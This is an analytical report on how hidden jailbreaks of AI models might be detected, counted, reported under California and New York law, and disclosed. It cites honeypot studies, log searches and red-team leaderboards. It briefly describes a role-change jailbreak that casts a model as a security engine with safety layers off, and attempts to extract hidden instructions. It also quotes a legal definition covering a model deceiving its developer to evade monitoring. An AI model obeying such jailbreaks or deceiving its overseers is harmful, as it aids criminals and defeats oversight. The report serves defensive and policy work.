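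A jailbreak alone is weak evidence about a model's aims, but it does show how well the model's training carries over to new situations. Some jailbreaks are more informative than others. Ordinary users will probably never see a failure that requires a strange input that took weeks to find, but they could accidentally cause one that only requires rephrasing a request in plain language. They might not recognise the forbidden answer as a flaw, so the failures that reveal most about everyday behaviour could be missing from the public record even if nobody hides them.

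## How could hidden jailbreaks be found or counted?

Investigators can find some hidden jailbreaks, but outsiders have no reliable way to count them. Forum monitoring, test purchases and decoy servers detect only people who advertise jailbreaks, sell them or probe strangers' computers. A provider can do more, because once it learns of a jailbreak, it can search its stored conversations for earlier uses. But the new reporting laws in California and New York would rarely require it to disclose the results.

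### Forums and test purchases

Analysts who watch criminal forums can see advertisements, buyers' complaints and any prompts that members share. Watching forums works best for stolen access, because a seller can advertise a key without giving it away. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for these credentials, as well as attacks that left victims with hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. A seller can say much less about a jailbreak without revealing it, and someone who keeps one for their own use has no reason to post.

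Monitoring also misses closed groups. An analyst may have to pose as a criminal to join one, and its members may expect a contribution, such as a working jailbreak. Police can sometimes get legal authority for undercover work, but an academic who handed over a working jailbreak would be helping the members commit crimes.

A test purchase can show whether there is a jailbreak behind an advertisement and which model it targets. But the money goes to a criminal, and the product may run on stolen API keys, so even a harmless test can use a victim's account. Test purchases also miss anything that sellers won't sell to strangers. One suspicious seller refused to sell to Lin and colleagues.

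Buyers could learn more by sending a harmless request containing a unique phrase through the criminal service and having a provider search its logs for that phrase. If the phrase turned up, the provider could read the hidden instructions around it, even if the seller had told the chatbot not to reveal them. If it didn't, the service probably ran on an open-weight model or another company's model.

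### Decoy model servers

A honeypot is a decoy computer that records the people who try to attack or misuse it. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built one that imitates Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, and nearly 20,000 Ollama servers are open to anyone on the internet.

The researchers ran four decoys for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. Two were in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. No AI model ran behind them. In each place, one decoy gave a fixed reply to every prompt, while the other kept track of a visitor's earlier requests and could do simple sums or repeat a word.

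More than half of all requests were for a list of the server's models. Of the 55,835 prompts that visitors sent, more than half asked the model to do sums, probably to check that the server worked. Only 19 tested whether the model would refuse a harmful request, such as one for instructions for making an illegal drug.

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports a larger trial that began in late October. Lenhard's company, Vectoral, sells fraud detection and used the decoys to collect data for its product.

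| | Elzer and colleagues | Lenhard |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | 4 | 14 |
| Time running | 84 days | 4 weeks |
| Requests | 290,887 | 426,832 |
| Internet addresses | 2,793 | 11,312 |
| Requests for information about the server or its models | 79% | 77% |
| Attempts to get past safeguards | 19 | About 7,700, including attempts to extract hidden instructions |

The two studies counted different things, so the huge difference in the last row may be misleading. Elzer and colleagues put questions about the model or its system in a separate category, which had 4,148 prompts. Request counts can also mislead, because one program can send the same message thousands of times. Lenhard's 7,700 attempts came from only 32 addresses. One attempt described the model as a security engine with every safety layer switched off, much like the "special mode" jailbreaks people shared in 2023.

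Neither study provides much evidence about private jailbreaks of commercial models. Someone who has one for Claude or ChatGPT has no reason to try it on a stranger's Ollama server, where uncensored models are available anyway. Visitors to Elzer and colleagues' decoys tried to download such models 501 times. The decoys also couldn't show whether a jailbreak worked, because they had no model to jailbreak. Careful visitors may leave before revealing anything. Some of Lenhard's visitors asked a riddle about sheep and changed the numbers each time, which would expose a decoy that relied on prepared answers.

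Decoys are better at detecting people who steal access than people who use hidden jailbreaks. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) traced attacks on the researchers' decoys to a business that resold access to AI systems. The security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 and found two campaigns to map AI servers.

A provider could build a more relevant decoy by leaving fake customer keys where thieves look for them. Thieves who used the keys would send their requests to the real model, along with any jailbreaks they had. But answering those requests could help someone commit a crime, and constantly refusing them would reveal the trap.

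The Ollama study avoided that problem by using decoys with no model behind them. Elzer and colleagues also got their university's permission, made sure the decoys never contacted anyone first, and disguised visitors' internet addresses before publishing the data. The last step matters because European law can treat these addresses as personal data.

### The provider's own logs

A provider's logs should contain every recent attack on its hosted models, but finding an unfamiliar jailbreak in them is hard. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider handles 100 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them use a private jailbreak. Suppose also that an automated search catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 ordinary conversations. It would flag 900 real cases and about 100,000 ordinary conversations, so more than 99% of its flags would be false.

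The search is much easier once the provider knows what to look for. After someone reports a jailbreak, engineers can check whether anybody used it earlier, as Bilge and Dumitras did for zero-days with Symantec's records. If a provider did this for every report, it would learn how many of the jailbreaks were in use before they were reported, and for how long.

The search can go back only as far as the stored conversations do. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, so a jailbreak that someone had used for a year would appear to be a month old. Keeping conversations for years would show more accurately when a jailbreak was first used, but it would also expose millions of innocent customers' conversations to employees, courts and thieves. The search can also miss reworded versions of a jailbreak, and it can't find one that nobody has reported or recognised.

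### Seized and leaked records

When police or a company take over a criminal service, its records may contain prompts, payments and dates that the seller would never have published. Those records could show when a jailbreak first worked and when it stopped, as one private group's records did for the software exploits in RAND's study. Leaked records can also show that there was little to find. For example, the source code that Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined contained an ordinary Mistral model with some extra instructions.

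These records come only from people who were caught or betrayed. A leak may be incomplete or altered by whoever released it. Seized files often contain victims' personal data, and a court may keep them sealed during an investigation. Whoever holds the files may also withhold the prompts, as Microsoft did in the Storm-2139 case.

### Rediscovery by expert testers

Independent experts may find the same jailbreak that a criminal is hiding, and the provider can then fix it without catching the criminal. For its AI Security Leaderboard, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. If experts can break a model for $300, criminals probably can too, but someone with a different method might still succeed where the experts fail.

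*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes manual testing as critical for finding new kinds of attack, and says that greater automation blurs the line between searching for flaws and running a standard benchmark. A program that replays old jailbreaks can show whether a provider has fixed them, but it won't find a secret method unless that method resembles one of them.

Testers who find a jailbreak can't tell from their own work whether a criminal already has it. To find out, they need the provider to search its logs. They may also lose their accounts if they test without permission, and a successful test can leave them with dangerous instructions that they have to store securely.

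### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in the next are marked. The same calculation can estimate the number of jailbreaks from the overlap between two lists, such as a bounty programme's and a testing institute's.

Suppose one list has 100 flaws, another has 80 and they share 40. The first list contains half of the flaws on the second, so it presumably contains half of all flaws:

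estimated total = 100 × 80 / 40 = 200

The lists name 140 different flaws between them, which suggests that both have missed another 60.

Suppose that 300 more flaws are held by people neither list covers. The true total is then 500, but the lists still have 100 and 80 flaws with 40 in common, so the estimate is still 200. It is too low because it assumes that every flaw has the same chance of getting onto a list, and these 300 had no chance. A third list wouldn't reveal them either, unless it covered some of the people who hold them.

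The estimate can also be wrong when every flaw has some chance of appearing. Suppose each list has an 80% chance of including each of 100 easy flaws and a 10% chance of including each of 100 hard ones. Each list will have about 90 flaws, and the two lists will share about 65. The estimate will be about 125, although the true number is 200. Both lists contain mostly the same easy flaws, which makes them look more complete than they are.

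Errors in matching can raise the estimate. If the people comparing the lists miss ten of the 40 shared flaws because they are worded differently, they will estimate 267 flaws instead of 200. An exclusive bounty has a similar effect, because a finder who can report a jailbreak to only one programme cannot put it on both lists.

Elzer and colleagues' decoys provide real figures for this calculation. Their two simpler decoys recorded 1,799 addresses and the two more responsive ones recorded 1,859. Together, the four recorded 2,793 different addresses, so 865 must have contacted both types. The formula gives about 3,870 addresses, which means the decoys missed about 1,070.

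That figure estimates the number of addresses used to look for open servers, not the number of people looking. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, and Elzer and colleagues suggest that some attackers may have spread their work across many addresses, in which case the formula would count one attacker many times. The formula would also miss anyone who doesn't probe strangers' servers, which probably includes most people with a private jailbreak of a commercial model.

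### Sharing reports

AI companies already share some jailbreaks with each other. The Frontier Model Forum announced a voluntary agreement for this in March 2025, and its *Progress Update* confirmed in February 2026 that members had exchanged "jailbreak repositories". The forum also planned a trial with AI companies outside it. Sharing helps providers fix a jailbreak that works on several models, but the exchange is confidential. Members could publish how many jailbreaks appear on more than one company's list without revealing the methods, and outsiders could use that number to estimate the total.

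The companies would first have to agree on what to count. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the forum had proposed a common severity rating, similar to the one the software industry uses for vulnerabilities. The rating is based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use. Anthropic had already drafted its own scale with outside partners.

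Another proposal, still at the planning stage in August, was the Open Secure AI Alliance's Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

Independent researchers have gained less. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many of these companies, yet he finds that they still dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own deadlines for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. Legal protection for outsiders still depends mainly on each company's promise not to sue.

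### Would the new laws require a report?

A developer that discovers criminals using a jailbreak would usually not have to report it under either state's law. California's law, *California SB 53* (2025), and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define them in the same four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
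- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A jailbreak isn't on the list, so criminal use of one counts only if it leads to a listed incident. The second type is the most likely route, but its threshold is very high. A catastrophic risk is one in which a model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

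Suppose a gang uses a jailbroken model to write ransomware and does $50 million of damage to a hospital chain. The developer wouldn't have to report it, because the damage is below the $1 billion threshold. Even an attack that did $2 billion of damage might not count if the gang directed the model throughout, since the laws cover cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A jailbreak that gave expert help with a chemical weapon would count if the weapon killed 60 people, unless the information was already public. If nobody had used the weapon yet, there would be no harm to report.

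The fourth definition could cover a jailbreak that made the model deceive its developer's monitoring, but in most jailbreaks the user deceives the model.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
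| Can the public request individual reports? | No | No |
| First yearly summary | January 2027 | January 2028 |

New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states' yearly summaries will combine incidents and leave out names and anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or public safety. California's is due first, by 1 January 2027, according to the state's listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary could accurately report no incidents even if criminals used dozens of jailbreaks that year.

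Other parts of the laws may reveal more. When large developers release a model, they have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including how much outside testers were involved. Developers also can't make materially false or misleading statements about these risks. A company that knew of a jailbreak for biological weapons would take a legal risk if it announced that its safeguards had no serious flaws. In New York, a large developer could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

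A broader duty to report would have drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that incident reporting and information sharing serve different purposes, and that confusing them could produce rules too broad to be useful or too narrow for proper oversight. It defines an incident report as typically going one way, from a company to an authority, after something has happened. The forum's members would have to obey any new rule, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. But a regulator that received every reworded prompt would struggle to find the serious ones. A rule that covered only universal jailbreaks and those criminals had used for serious harm would avoid most of this problem.

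### How much should finders and companies publish?

Publishing a jailbreak in full gives outsiders the most information. They can check that it works, try it on other companies' models and see whether it duplicates an earlier report, but so can criminals. The danger is greatest when the jailbreak works on several models, because a fix by one company leaves the others exposed. Immediate publication is easiest to defend when a provider has ignored private warnings, but even then the finder can usually describe what the jailbreak does without giving the prompt.

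Delaying publication lets providers fix the flaw before imitators learn of it. The delay can be shorter than for most software because customers don't have to install the fix, but it must be long enough for every affected company to respond and for someone to test whether a few changes in wording bring the jailbreak back. During the delay, customers don't know about the flaw, and any criminal who already has the jailbreak can keep using it.

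A company could instead publish only counts, such as how many serious jailbreaks it had confirmed, how long each took to fix and how many were already in use before anyone reported them. The last figure would be especially useful because it would show how often honest testers find jailbreaks that others are already exploiting. Counts give imitators very little to copy. But outsiders can't check them, and a company could improve its numbers by merging ten jailbreaks into one or rating serious ones as minor. An independent auditor with access to the reports and logs could catch this, but neither the auditor nor the company could count jailbreaks that nobody had noticed.

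Publishing test results can help attackers even when the methods are left out. Criminals can use FAR.AI's leaderboard to choose the models that are easiest to break, but customers can also use it to avoid those models, which puts pressure on companies with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a proposed minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use, which makes it harder for a company to argue that better protection is impractical.

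For most jailbreaks, the best compromise is probably to publish counts immediately and methods after every affected provider has had time to block them. Methods that produce instructions for biological or chemical weapons are an exception and should stay unpublished, because one imitator could do enormous harm with a version that still works. Outsiders can judge the model's safety from an independently confirmed description of what the jailbreak achieved.
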